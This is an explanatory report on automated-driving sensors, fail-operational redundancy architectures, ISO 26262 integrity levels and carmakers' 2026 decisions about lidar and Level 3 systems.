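# Automated driving with and without lidar: sensor redundancy, fail-operational design and the safety debate

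## Sensors, levels of automation and kinds of failure

In conditional automation, or Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions. The person behind the wheel may look away but must take over when the system requests it. Carmakers disagree about which sensors such a car needs, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when one of them fails.

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, while its driver reads a novel. The main front camera, behind the windscreen, stops delivering usable images, perhaps because a connector has come loose or the road has turned towards a low sun. In *Next generation Multi purpose camera* (2017), the car-parts supplier Bosch gave a range of "> 150m for vehicles" for one of its cameras. With a range of 150 metres, the car would take just over four seconds to pass every stationary object that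 the camera could have detected before it failed. The driver may not have put the book down by then, so the car has to rely on its remaining sensors.

### What each sensor measures

A camera's lens projects an image onto a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells, and software picks out the objects. Of the common sensors, only the camera can read the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. As Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a camera yields depth only through geometric estimation, in which the software works out distance from cues such as an object's apparent size. The software also has to estimate speed, from the change between images.

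A radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and times the echoes to measure distance. Motion towards or away from the car shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect) by 2*v*/λ, where *v* is the closing speed and λ the wavelength of about 4 mm. A car closing on a stationary lorry at 130 km/h produces a shift of roughly 18.5 kHz, which the radar can measure within one cycle. But someone walking straight across the road has almost no speed along the radar's line of sight, so the Doppler effect helps least in that case.

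A lidar does something similar with laser light. It fires pulses in many directions and times each return, producing a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. An echo from an object 230 metres away comes back after about 1.5 millionths of a second. Pulsed lidars infer speed from successive scans, but a newer type measures it directly by comparing frequencies, as radar does.

Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound. AUMOVIO (2025), another parts supplier, uses them to find parking spaces and measure the distance to nearby obstacles. They reach a few metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in about 0.15 seconds, so they don't help with the motorway problem.

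The ranges and resolutions in the table come from manufacturers' data sheets. The radar figures are from AUMOVIO's *ARS 548 RDI long range radar sensor 77 GHz* (2025) and Bosch's *Front radar premium*, the lidar figures are from Hesai's *3D Lidar Solutions for ADAS*, and the ultrasonic figures are from Bosch. The camera's resolution is the angle covered by the lens divided by the number of pixels across the image, based on Bosch camera heads with 3,840 pixels and lenses that cover 30°, 120° or 190°. The weather entries summarize the review by Possenti and colleagues and two surveys, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). The entries on dirt also draw on how each sensor works.

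| | Camera | Radar | Lidar | Ultrasonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | over 150 m for vehicles (2017 model) | about 300 m | 230–300 m for a dark target (10% reflectivity) | 0.15–5.5 m |
| Horizontal resolution | 0.03° per pixel (120° lens), 0.008° (30° lens) | 1.0–1.7° | 0.06–0.08° | very low |
| Direct speed measurement | no | yes, to 0.1–0.2 km/h | only frequency-comparing types | no |
| Darkness | weak | good | good | good |
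| Glare | weak | good | good | good |
| Fog | loses contrast | good | loses range, false near echoes | good at short range |
| Heavy rain | weak | good | weaker | fair |
| Dirt on the sensor | hides part of the image | a film of water or dust weakens the signal | blocks part of the scan | can block the echo |

Manufacturers choose their own test conditions, and Hesai, a lidar manufacturer, describes its figures as typical values under specific test conditions. The differences between the sensors are large enough to hold despite this. At 200 metres, one degree spans 3.5 metres, about the width of a motorway lane. A radar with that resolution can merge a stopped car with the barrier beside it, unless the two differ in distance or speed, which radar separates far better than direction. At the same distance, the lidar's 0.08° spans 28 cm, and a camera pixel behind the 30° lens covers less than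 3 cm. Both radars in the table are imaging radars, the newer kind that also measures height.

The surveys do not quite agree about lidar in bad weather. *All You Need for Object Detection* rates it "poor", level with the camera, whereas *Robust Vision Systems* credits it with accurate detection in many adverse conditions and a loss of performance in heavy rain, fog or snow. For fog the pessimists have the better case, and the arithmetic shows why. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, the model of lidar in fog is

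*P*(received) ∝ *P*(emitted) · exp(−2α*R*)

where *R* is the distance to the object, α measures the density of the fog, and the 2 is there because the light has to cross the fog twice. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility. With 50 metres of visibility, the densest of the dataset's three fogs, an object 50 metres away returns exp(−6), or a quarter of one percent, of the light it would return in clear air. The droplets also scatter light straight back. Where that scatter outshines the weakened echo, the lidar records a point in the empty air just ahead. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review of imaging radar, likewise puts the largest effect of fog and smoke on lidar.

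*FogDrive* adds no artificial fog effect to its radar data, on the ground that this would be an artefact and not a real failure. Radar has other problems, which Possenti and colleagues list as ghost targets from signals that bounce off several surfaces, interference between radars, and water or dust on the cover. They also note that researchers have studied radar faults far less than camera or lidar faults, so some of radar's good reputation may reflect the smaller amount of research.

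Cameras have improved at recording scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, which used to be their greatest weakness. Sony (2025) announced a car camera chip with a dynamic range of up to 150 dB, which means it can record brightnesses about 30 million times apart in one scene. The range drops to 120 dB, or a million to one, in the mode that suppresses the flicker of LED lights. However, no chip can do much about sunlight that a dirty windscreen scatters across the image.

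The table shows that cameras, lidar and radar struggle in different conditions, but it does not show which combination is enough. That depends on what the manufacturer tells the driver the car can do. Reviews usually draw hasty conclusions from such tables. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), for example, treats the sensors' complementary strengths as proof that a car must combine them.

### Who watches the road

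*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5 by which driving tasks the human and the system each perform. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here.

| | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, partial automation | the system | the driver | the driver |
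| Level 3, conditional automation | the system | the system | the person in the driver's seat, on request |
| Level 4, high automation | the system | the system | the system |

The fallback is whoever steps in when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle. At Level 3 that person has to be receptive, which is a weaker duty than watching. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm when it rings without having watched it beforehand. A Level 3 driver reading a novel is in that position. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same car may offer a Level 2 function on country roads and a Level 3 function in motorway traffic. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the human, whether or not the human fulfils it, so a Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention is still the only one assigned to watch the road.

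SAE International calls the request to take over a request to intervene. The more common term in Europe is transition demand, from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. Some transition demands come from events that the system knows about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit. Others come from road works, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load that falls off a lorry or a failure in the car itself. After making the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, according to SAE International. That is imprecise, but even in five seconds a car at 130 km/h travels 180 metres.

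If the driver does not respond, or if a severe failure occurs, the system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping the car on the hard shoulder if it can get there and otherwise in a lane. SAE International's Level 3 is more lenient than the UN regulation, since it includes systems that can stop safely by themselves only in some places. Under the regulation, the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else threatens safe operation at the same time. If one camera fails, the system therefore normally issues a transition demand and drives on, and the remaining sensors have to guide the car for those seconds.

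All these promises hold only inside the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed the system. The UN regulation limits lane-keeping systems to roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version of the rules allowed up to 60 km/h in a single lane, which in effect made the system a traffic-jam assistant. The next version allowed up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

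After that step, a sensor with ample range for a traffic jam may be marginal on an open motorway. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if avoiding it would take braking of 5 m/s² or more. At that rate, a car needs *v*²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, not counting reaction time.

The same calculation also gives the maximum speed for a given detection range. A system that can detect nothing beyond 50 metres can stop in time only from about 80 km/h or less. The regulation therefore distinguishes the top speed that the maker declares for ideal conditions from the speed that the system may use in current conditions, which depends on the weather and the state of its sensors. In fog, the car slows down or hands over to the driver, which is less convenient but need not be less safe. This requires the system to notice how poor its sensing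 has become, a function called degradation detection.

### Broken, overwhelmed or backed up

A system has a fault when a part stops working as designed, like a watch that has stopped. It has a performance limitation when every part works as designed but the system still cannot do its job in some conditions, like a watch without luminous hands in a dark room. In the opening scene, the loose connector is a fault, and the low sun exposes a performance limitation.

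The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. In ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. It can lead to an error, which is a difference between the measured value and the correct one, and then to a failure, when the part stops doing what it should. Researchers often use these terms more loosely. Possenti and colleagues knowingly use "fault" for the problems covered by both standards, and sort faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined ones. Only the environmental group matches the performance limitations of ISO 21448. Hardware, calibration and software problems are faults in the strict sense, and the combined group often mixes the two kinds.

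A broken camera and a dazzled one need different remedies. Replacing a broken camera with an identical one fixes the fault, but the replacement would be just as vulnerable to glare. A broken camera is also easier for the car to detect. A camera with a loose connector sends no data, which any computer can detect, whereas a dazzled camera keeps sending well-formed images that show very little of the road.

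People also confuse fail-safe and fail-operational design. A kettle that switches itself off when it boils dry is fail-safe. The lamps in an operating theatre have to be fail-operational, switching to a backup supply when the mains fails, because a patient in surgery is not safe in the dark. SAE International's examples show how the driver's role determines which kind a car needs. When a Level 1 steering aid loses a camera, it displays a message and disengages at once, which is acceptable because the driver is already watching. When a Level 3 system loses a radar and can no longer reliably detect objects ahead, it asks the driver to take over, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. The UN regulation adds to the confusion by placing its requirement to manage all situations, including failures, under the heading "System Safety and Fail-safe Response". A fail-operational car has to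 keep working until the driver has taken over or it has stopped safely, but it does not have to finish its journey.

The most harmful confusion in the sensor debate is between a duplicate sensor and one that detects something else. Two identical smoke alarms in a hallway are duplicates, so if the battery in one runs out, the other still detects smoke. A smoke alarm and a carbon monoxide alarm make a house safer than either would alone, but neither can replace the other. Cars are harder to judge because their sensors partly overlap. Camera and radar can both detect a lorry ahead, so radar is a real backup for that task. When the sun is low, it is a better backup than a second camera because it works on a different principle. Engineers call this diverse redundancy. Radar cannot back up the camera for reading painted lane lines.

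When the car in the opening scene loses a camera, the information it has left depends on the task as much as on the number of sensors. With radar, it still knows the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, but to stay in its lane it has to rely on something else, perhaps a digital map, the path of that vehicle or another camera. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that bridges a short stretch of faded lane markings in much this way. If the car also has lidar, it can measure the shape of the road edge and barriers, and often detect the lane lines too, since paint reflects laser light more strongly than asphalt. With cameras alone, it needs a second camera that covers the same stretch of road and has not been disabled by the same cause as the first.

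Carmakers use cameras alone, cameras with radar, or cameras with both radar and lidar. In *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, Weißenberg (2026) writes that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis (Level 4), and most other makers combine several sensor types. He adds that neither camp's cars reliably recognise unusual situations. Supporters of all three sensor types argue that each covers conditions or objects the other two miss, and that a driver who is not watching cannot make up for a gap. Supporters of cameras with radar argue that modern radar already provides an independent measurement of distance and speed in weather where lidar fails, and that lidar adds too little to be necessary. Supporters of cameras alone argue that roads were designed for human sight, that good enough software can recover distance from images, and that each further sensor type produces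 conflicting data that the software has to resolve.

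## How a car is built to keep driving after a fault

A Level 2 system can respond to almost any fault by no longer sending commands, because its driver is already watching the road. Engineers call this fail-silent behaviour. A Level 3 system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps driving after a fault, because its driver may need several seconds to take over. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) examines a BMW design that meets this requirement.

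### The first nineteen seconds

SAE International asks only for several seconds of continued driving, but the United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems normally requires at least 10 seconds between the transition demand and the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. While stopping, the system must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes 36.1 / 4 = 9 seconds and 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres.

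| Time since the transition demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the system has detected the fault and requests a takeover | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | the warning escalates and adds a haptic signal, such as vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s | the minimum risk manoeuvre starts | 361 m |
| 19 s | the car is stationary | 524 m |

The car therefore has to sense, steer and brake for about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the fault. Both inputs are limits, so these figures are the minimum for a car that holds its speed while it waits. Braking more gently, at 2 m/s², takes 28 seconds and 687 metres. The regulation lets the system slow down during the wait, which shortens the distance. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, it also allows an immediate stop and harder braking. At 4 m/s², an immediate stop still takes 9 seconds.

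Speed makes a large difference. The first version of DRIVE PILOT, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on German motorways, according to the company's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022). The same calculation for 60 km/h gives 14 seconds and 201 metres.

After a fault, the car may have to drive 524 metres, which is beyond the range of any common car sensor. Even a radar with a range of 300 metres does not cover the last 220 metres at the moment of the fault. The car therefore cannot rely on a stored picture of the road, and some of its sensors have to keep working. Above 60 km/h, the regulation also requires the system to be able to change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, so that the car can reach the hard shoulder. The car needs sensors covering the lanes beside and behind it to do this. If a fault disables them, it has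 to stop in its own lane.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Everything from the sensors to the brakes has to work, or have a backup, for those 19 seconds. The BMW design has a main channel and a fallback channel, and either can drive the car alone. Mercedes-Benz describes the parts of DRIVE PILOT in more detail.

DRIVE PILOT uses radar, lidar, cameras, ultrasonic sensors, a road moisture sensor and microphones. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) explains that their fields of view overlap where necessary, so the backup for a sensor is often one of another type. The system detects when a sensor sends nothing, and it compares sensors to catch implausible data. For example, it checks a radar echo against the stereo camera and the lidar before braking for what may be a bridge or a manhole cover. The UN regulation also requires continuous self-checks, such as confirming that the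 system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range after the car starts. After losing a sensor, the car can still hold its lane and distance, though with fewer cross-checks. If it can no longer detect the lane markings, it follows the lane geometry in its digital map for a while and then issues a transition demand.

BMW's main channel spreads path planning and motion control over separate control units, while the fallback channel does both jobs on one. A unit that detects a dangerous internal fault shuts down, and the other units detect that its messages have stopped. After a switch to the fallback channel, the car still follows its path but has to slow down. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a supplier's design in which a whole control unit counts as faulty if one of its object-recognition chips fails. This takes working hardware out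 of use, but a partly working computer is much harder to predict than one that has stopped.

The control units exchange messages over data buses, which are shared cables. BMW's system has five of them and 25 separate signal connections. Each message carries protection against corruption. The receiver treats a corrupted message as missing, so it has only one kind of failure to handle. A single missing message does not trigger a handover. In Schmid and colleagues' model, a connection counts as failed after three missed messages. Waiting for repeated misses uses up part of the 200 milliseconds that the design allows between a failure and a working fallback. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in 200 milliseconds. After a bus failure, the car continues on whichever channel can still communicate.

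DRIVE PILOT has an additional electrical system with its own battery. In the BMW design, when a circuit fails, every unit it powers stops communicating, and the other circuit must then power a complete channel. The backup supply only has to last until the driver takes over or the car stops.

In an ordinary car, the driver can still steer and brake by muscle if the electric steering or the brake electronics fail. A Level 3 car needs other backups. Mercedes-Benz duplicates the steering motor and the wheel speed sensors, and builds redundancy into the brakes. BMW has two electric steering systems and two braking systems. The car can detect a faulty steering or braking unit because the unit either sends a fault message or stops communicating. The backup units have fewer functions than the main ones, so if only the main computers fail, BMW's fallback computer keeps using the main steering and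 brakes.

BMW does not duplicate the engine or motor that drives the car. If it fails, the car loses speed, which it would have to do anyway. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) likewise argues that selective and unequal redundancy can preserve the necessary functions of Level 4 cars with less complexity.

A car with one spare channel can keep driving after one fault, but not after every combination of two. If the fallback channel's power supply fails, the car continues on its main channel, but it can no longer steer if the main steering fails too. The system therefore issues a transition demand after losing a spare, even though the car still drives normally.

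### Which channel drives when they disagree

In the BMW design, seven control units jointly decide which channel drives, because a fault in a single deciding computer could block the switch. Each unit runs a small program that can be initialising, ready, active or passive, and sends its state to the others. Normally the main channel's units are active and the fallback's are ready. When a main unit turns passive or stops sending its state, the others deactivate its channel and activate the fallback. They do not switch back even if the fault disappears, because a loose connector that kept making and breaking contact could then switch the car repeatedly between channels.

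The seven programs together have more than six thousand possible combinations of states, too many for engineers to examine by hand. Schmid and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated rule. They examined single faults and pairs of faults, and found errors that other analyses would have missed. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020), a companion paper, classifies the layout as "2-out-of-2", meaning two channels that each diagnose their own faults.

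Self-diagnosis is also the weakness of this layout. A main channel that plans a path into a stationary lorry but has no internal error reports no fault and stays in control. An independent checker can catch such errors. In TTTech Auto's version, a primary computer plans the driving, a monitor checks each plan, and a fallback computer always has a stopping manoeuvre ready. A decision unit passes on the primary's commands unless the monitor rejects them, in which case it switches to the fallback's.

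*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a layout avoids new weak points. The monitor compares each plan with its own model of the surroundings so that it does not inherit the primary's mistakes. The car has two decision units, each simple enough for engineers to verify completely. If the monitor rejects both plans or stops responding, the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance. From 130 km/h, it brakes for at least 9 seconds along a path that no computer is updating.

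A checker can accept a dangerous plan or reject a safe one, and even a correct rejection may leave the car with few options. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several layouts in tests where the main channel misperceived the car's surroundings. Every layout except the single-channel one detected the dangerous plan. The basic checker layout then had to abandon the main channel and make an emergency stop, while layouts with complete parallel channels could usually switch to another channel and keep driving.

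Voting needs three channels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through an example of emergency braking on a motorway, where a vehicle partly blocks the car's lane. Radar, camera and lidar channels each track objects and calculate the car's stopping distance. The brakes come on when at least two of the three channels request it, so the car brakes at the median of their trigger distances.

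An example with invented distances shows the trade-off in requiring two of three channels to agree before the car brakes. A car travelling at 130 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 111 metres to stop. Suppose its three channels detect an obstacle at 200, 100 and 40 metres. The first channel requests braking at 111 metres, but the vote succeeds only at 100 metres, when the second channel detects the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 45 km/h. If one request were enough, the car would stop just in time. But then a phantom object in any one channel would also cause an emergency stop on a motorway, endangering the traffic behind.

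BMW's production system, the Personal Pilot L3, mixes checking with voting. According to *Safety integrity framework*, a comfort channel that combines all the sensors normally drives the car. Separate safety checks, each based on one type of sensor, run alongside it, and the car switches to a safe fallback path only when two or more of them find a violation.

Voting on a whole driving plan is harder than voting on whether to brake. Three correct channels may choose three different but good paths around an obstacle, so the voter has to count similar plans as agreeing. If no two plans are similar enough, the car falls back on its stored stopping manoeuvre even though nothing is broken. Drago and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a "bad majority", in which two faulty channels agree on the same dangerous plan and the voter follows them.

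Drago and colleagues calculated how four layouts for a Level 4 motorway system would fare over 35,000 operating hours. The layout with separate checkers for the main and the fallback computer was the least likely to end in a dangerous state. The layout that used voting kept the car in operation longest, as long as healthy channels rarely disagreed. If they disagreed about once in 10,000 hours, it was the worst of the four on both safety and time in operation, because the disagreements caused many emergency stops, 15% of which are assumed to fail in the baseline calculation. The results compare designs rather than forecast how real cars would perform, since the calculation uses the same assumed failure rate for each complex computer and includes no repairs. In a Level 3 car, the UN regulation forbids activating the system while a fault affects its safe operation, so faults have less chance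 to accumulate.

Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that The Autonomous, an industry and academic group founded by TTTech Auto, also compared published layouts and rated those that combine a main computer, a checker and a fallback as the most suitable. TTTech Auto promotes a layout of that kind, and two of the five people who wrote the paper by Drago and colleagues work there, but that paper found that voting is better at keeping the system in operation. The better choice depends on how much harm a stop does. In a Level 3 car with a person in the driver's seat, an early handover does little harm, which favours a cautious checker.

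### Integrity levels and the arithmetic of spares

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, gives each safety requirement a grade, called an automotive safety integrity level, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers derive the grade from how often the situation occurs, how bad the harm could be and how well the driver could be expected to prevent it. At Level 3 automation, a driver who is reading will not catch a steering fault that an attentive driver may catch, so the same fault can require a stricter grade.

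The level determines how thoroughly engineers have to work. For the level B voter in its braking example, *Safety integrity framework* lists automated code analysis and tests that execute every line and branch. In BMW's design, keeping the car on its path is a level D requirement in normal operation but level B on the fallback channel, because the car slows down after the switch. The switching logic has level D.

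Developing a complex computer to level D is expensive, so the standard allows decomposition, the splitting of one requirement over redundant parts. Two controllers developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement if each can fulfil it alone and they are sufficiently independent. If they are not independent, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out, both must be developed to the original level. Two steering controllers that draw power from the same voltage regulator would not be sufficiently independent, because a regulator failure would stop both. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by engineers who helped to develop the standard, found that companies did not always apply the method as intended.

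Splitting a requirement relaxes the demands on design work but not the limit on random hardware faults, which occur when a sound component wears out or breaks. The level D target still applies to these faults, as *Article #56* by the consultancy FS Micro explains. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)* gives the target as 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at level D and 10⁻⁷ at levels B and C. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, an article in the engineering magazine In Compliance, assumes that a typical car operates for 9,500 hours over its life. At the level D target, a million cars would therefore have about 95 dangerous failures over their lifetimes.

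Suppose a steering controller fails at random once in a million hours on average, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The car needs at least one working controller until the driver takes over or the car stops.

| Design | Calculation | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the target |
| Two, every fault detected at once | 2 × 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ × 19 s / 3,600 s) | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
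| Two, faults in the idle spare undetected | ½ × (10⁻⁶)² × 9,500, averaged over the car's life | about 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the target |
| Two, but 1% of faults stop both | 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 | 10⁻⁸, the whole target |

If the car detects every fault, both controllers are lost only if the second fails within the same 19 seconds as the first, which almost never happens. If the spare can fail undetected, it may have been broken for years when the car needs it, and the risk is several hundred thousand times higher. The units of an idle fallback channel therefore keep reporting that they are ready. As the last row shows, a small share of common-cause failures is enough to use up the entire allowance.

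### Working hardware and wrong conclusions

This arithmetic covers only parts that break. ISO (2018) states that the part of the standard on decomposition "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, so it excludes performance limitations. Suppose a clean, working camera delivers a sharp image of an overturned trailer, and the software classifies the trailer's pale roof as open road. Every message arrives and every unit reports normal status, so the car does not switch to its fallback. Switching would not help if the fallback ran the same software on the same image.

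The Chinese motoring commentator 百姓评车 (2026), in *L3冗余架构，距离L3落地还有多远？*, accuses carmakers of blurring this difference when they advertise fully redundant Level 3 hardware, since it cannot correct a misjudged obstacle even when every backup works. The criticism is fair for duplicated computers, batteries and motors, but less fair for a checker that uses different sensors, because it can catch some misreadings.

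It is hard to establish how many mistakes voting among the sensors can catch. *Safety integrity framework* does not allow decomposition to lower the integrity level required of the three BMW-style sensor channels, because none of them can meet the original requirement alone. Each will sometimes miss an object while working exactly as designed. Their mistakes are also not fully independent, since radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. If both miss a stopped car that the camera has detected, they outvote the camera, and the emergency brake stays off unless the comfort channel has already responded.

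## Which carmakers use lidar, which do not, and the commercial reasons

Backup steering motors, brakes and batteries cost money, and so do the sensors that guide the car while it relies on them. In 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the two makers that had sold Level 3 cars in Germany, stopped offering Level 3 on their flagship saloons. That year Chinese makers obtained permits to test Level 3, GM and Rivian prepared to add lidar to cars that had none, and Volvo compensated owners for a lidar that no software had used.

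### Sensor sets in December 2026

The table lists Level 2 and Level 3 systems side by side because several makers use different sensors for the two levels. "Yes" means the car has that type of sensor, but the maker did not say how many. A dash means the figure was not in the announcements and press reports used for the table.

| Maker and system | Level | Cameras | Radars | Lidars | Top speed | Status |
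|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT | 3 | yes | yes | yes | 95 km/h in Germany, about 60 km/h in the US | dropped from the 2026 S-Class |
| Mercedes-Benz MB.Drive Assist Pro | 2 | 10 | 5 | none in the CLA; reports conflict on the S-Class | – | launching market by market |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | yes | yes | 1 | 60 km/h | dropped from the 7 Series in 2026 |
| Honda SENSING Elite | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 km/h | 100 cars leased in Japan from 2021 |
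| Volvo EX90 | 2 | 8 outside | 5 | none (formerly 1) | – | on sale; lidar functions cancelled |
| GM Super Cruise | 2 | yes | yes | none | – | on sale |
| GM "eyes-off" system | 3 expected | yes | yes | yes | – | announced for 2028, motorways first |
| Rivian R1, second generation | 2 | 10 | 5 | none | – | on sale |
| Rivian R2 with lidar | 2 at first | 11 | 5 | 1 | – | employees in late 2026, customers in 2027 |
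| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | yes | none | none | – | on sale |
| XPeng | 2 | yes | "pure vision" | none | – | on sale |
| Cars with Huawei's system | 2 | yes | yes | in the better-equipped versions | – | on sale |
| Changan | 3 | – | – | – | 50 km/h | conditional approval, Chongqing |
| BAIC Arcfox | 3 | – | – | – | 80 km/h | conditional approval, Beijing |
| BYD God's Eye Level 3 (Denza N9) | 3 | – | – | – | 120 km/h | test permit |
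| Volkswagen Group China | 3 | – | – | – | – | test permit, Hefei |

Press reports disagree on whether Mercedes-Benz's new Level 2 system uses lidar. InsideEVs lists 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors but no lidar, and ArenaEV attributes the lower price to the absence of lidar. WardsAuto, a trade magazine that spoke to company representatives over several months, includes lidar in the sensor suite. Both accounts may be right, because InsideEVs and ArenaEV describe the CLA, while WardsAuto mainly covers the S-Class.

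Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) describes XPeng as fully converted to "pure vision" and reports that the company has repeatedly denied that lidar will return. Chinese carmakers also use that label for cars that drop lidar but keep radar, so the article is stronger evidence that XPeng has dropped lidar than that it has dropped radar.

Most Level 3 activity is now in China, where Level 2 is already common. By July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 70.5% of new passenger cars there had Level 2 functions and 34.2% had a version that follows a navigation route. Xinhua's *Volkswagen entame des essais routiers de conduite autonome de niveau 3* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved one Level 3 model each from Changan and Arcfox for tests on selected roads. A second batch of approvals is under way, according to Global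 Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

Volkswagen announced its permit to test Level 3 driving in Hefei on 26 October 2026 and wants the technology ready in 2027 (Monika, 2026, *Volkswagen Group China secures Level 3 road-testing permit in Hefei*). BYD followed on 2 December with a permit to test at 120 km/h. Both permits are for testing, and buyers will have to wait longer. A senior BYD executive said in October that commercial use could come in 2028 (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*).

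### Volvo drops lidar

Volvo sold the EX90 with a lidar in a bubble above the windscreen, supplied by the American company Luminar, and planned the same for the ES90. According to CarExpert, Volvo had claimed that the technology could reduce serious crashes by up to 20%. But the software that was supposed to use the sensor never arrived. Volvo decided to make the lidar optional from 2026, then ended its contract with Luminar on 14 November 2025. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection a month later.

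In July 2026 Volvo confirmed that it had given up developing lidar functions for the EX90 and ES90, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026). As compensation, Norwegian owners get 18,000 kroner (about $1,900), Dutch owners get €1,500 and American owners get optional packages worth roughly $1,500.

Volvo said it dropped lidar because of its supplier. The statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Volvo Ends Relationship With Luminar, Drops Lidar For 2026 Models* cites supply chain risk and "Luminar's failure to meet its contractual obligations". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took the news as support for using cameras alone, but Electrek correctly objects that the EX90 keeps five radars as well as its cameras. The supplier's failure is only part of the explanation, because other companies make lidars and Volvo chose not to switch to one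 of them. It judged the remaining sensors good enough for a Level 2 car.

### Rivian adds it

Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, is adding lidar. Its second-generation R1 models use 10 external cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but in December 2025 the company announced a lidar for the smaller R2. In *Rivian Will Add Lidar in 2026, Says Tesla's Cameras Aren't Enough* (Feder, 2025), a spokesperson says that cameras, which are passive sensors, perform worse than lidar at night and in fog. This argument is much stronger for night than for fog, because fog also weakens lidar badly.

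Price was the other reason. James Philbin, Rivian's head of autonomy, told Levin (2025), in *This Upgrade Could Make The Rivian R2 Fully Autonomous—Eventually*, that a lidar now costs about as much as a front radar. The R2 still went on sale in June 2026 without one. Rivian defended the decision by citing its target of a $45,000 starting price, according to InsideEVs. Cars from the first batches may never get the eyes-off functions planned for later ones.

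Rivian's first cars with lidar go to employees before the end of 2026 and to customers in 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Rivian*, quotes an executive who puts the cost of the lidar at "a few hundred dollars". Rivian's package of paid autonomy features costs $2,500 once or $49.99 a month, according to Fortune (2025). If a lidar costs $300 and Rivian fits it to every car, one buyer in eight has to pay the $2,500 to cover the sensors, leaving aside the cost of the computer, the software and the rest of the package. Rivian also plans to use the lidar data to improve the software in its cars without lidar, so the sensor can be useful to the company even in cars whose owners don't pay for the features.

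GM is making the same change. Its current Level 2 system, Super Cruise, relies on maps that GM made with lidar, but the cars have no lidar, according to GreenCars. GM (2025) announced that the system that will let drivers look away will use lidar, radar and cameras, and contrasted this with "vision-only systems". It will come first to the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, then to petrol-engined SUVs and pickups, and then to crossovers, with no dates given for the later models, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

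### BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdraw Level 3

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 reached customers in 2024. According to BMW Group's announcement, it uses cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, a lidar and a detailed map. In March 2026 the company confirmed that the facelifted 7 Series would not offer the system. BMWBlog quotes the explanation given after the annual conference: "the demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable." The company said it would return to higher levels of automation once it had a workable business model.

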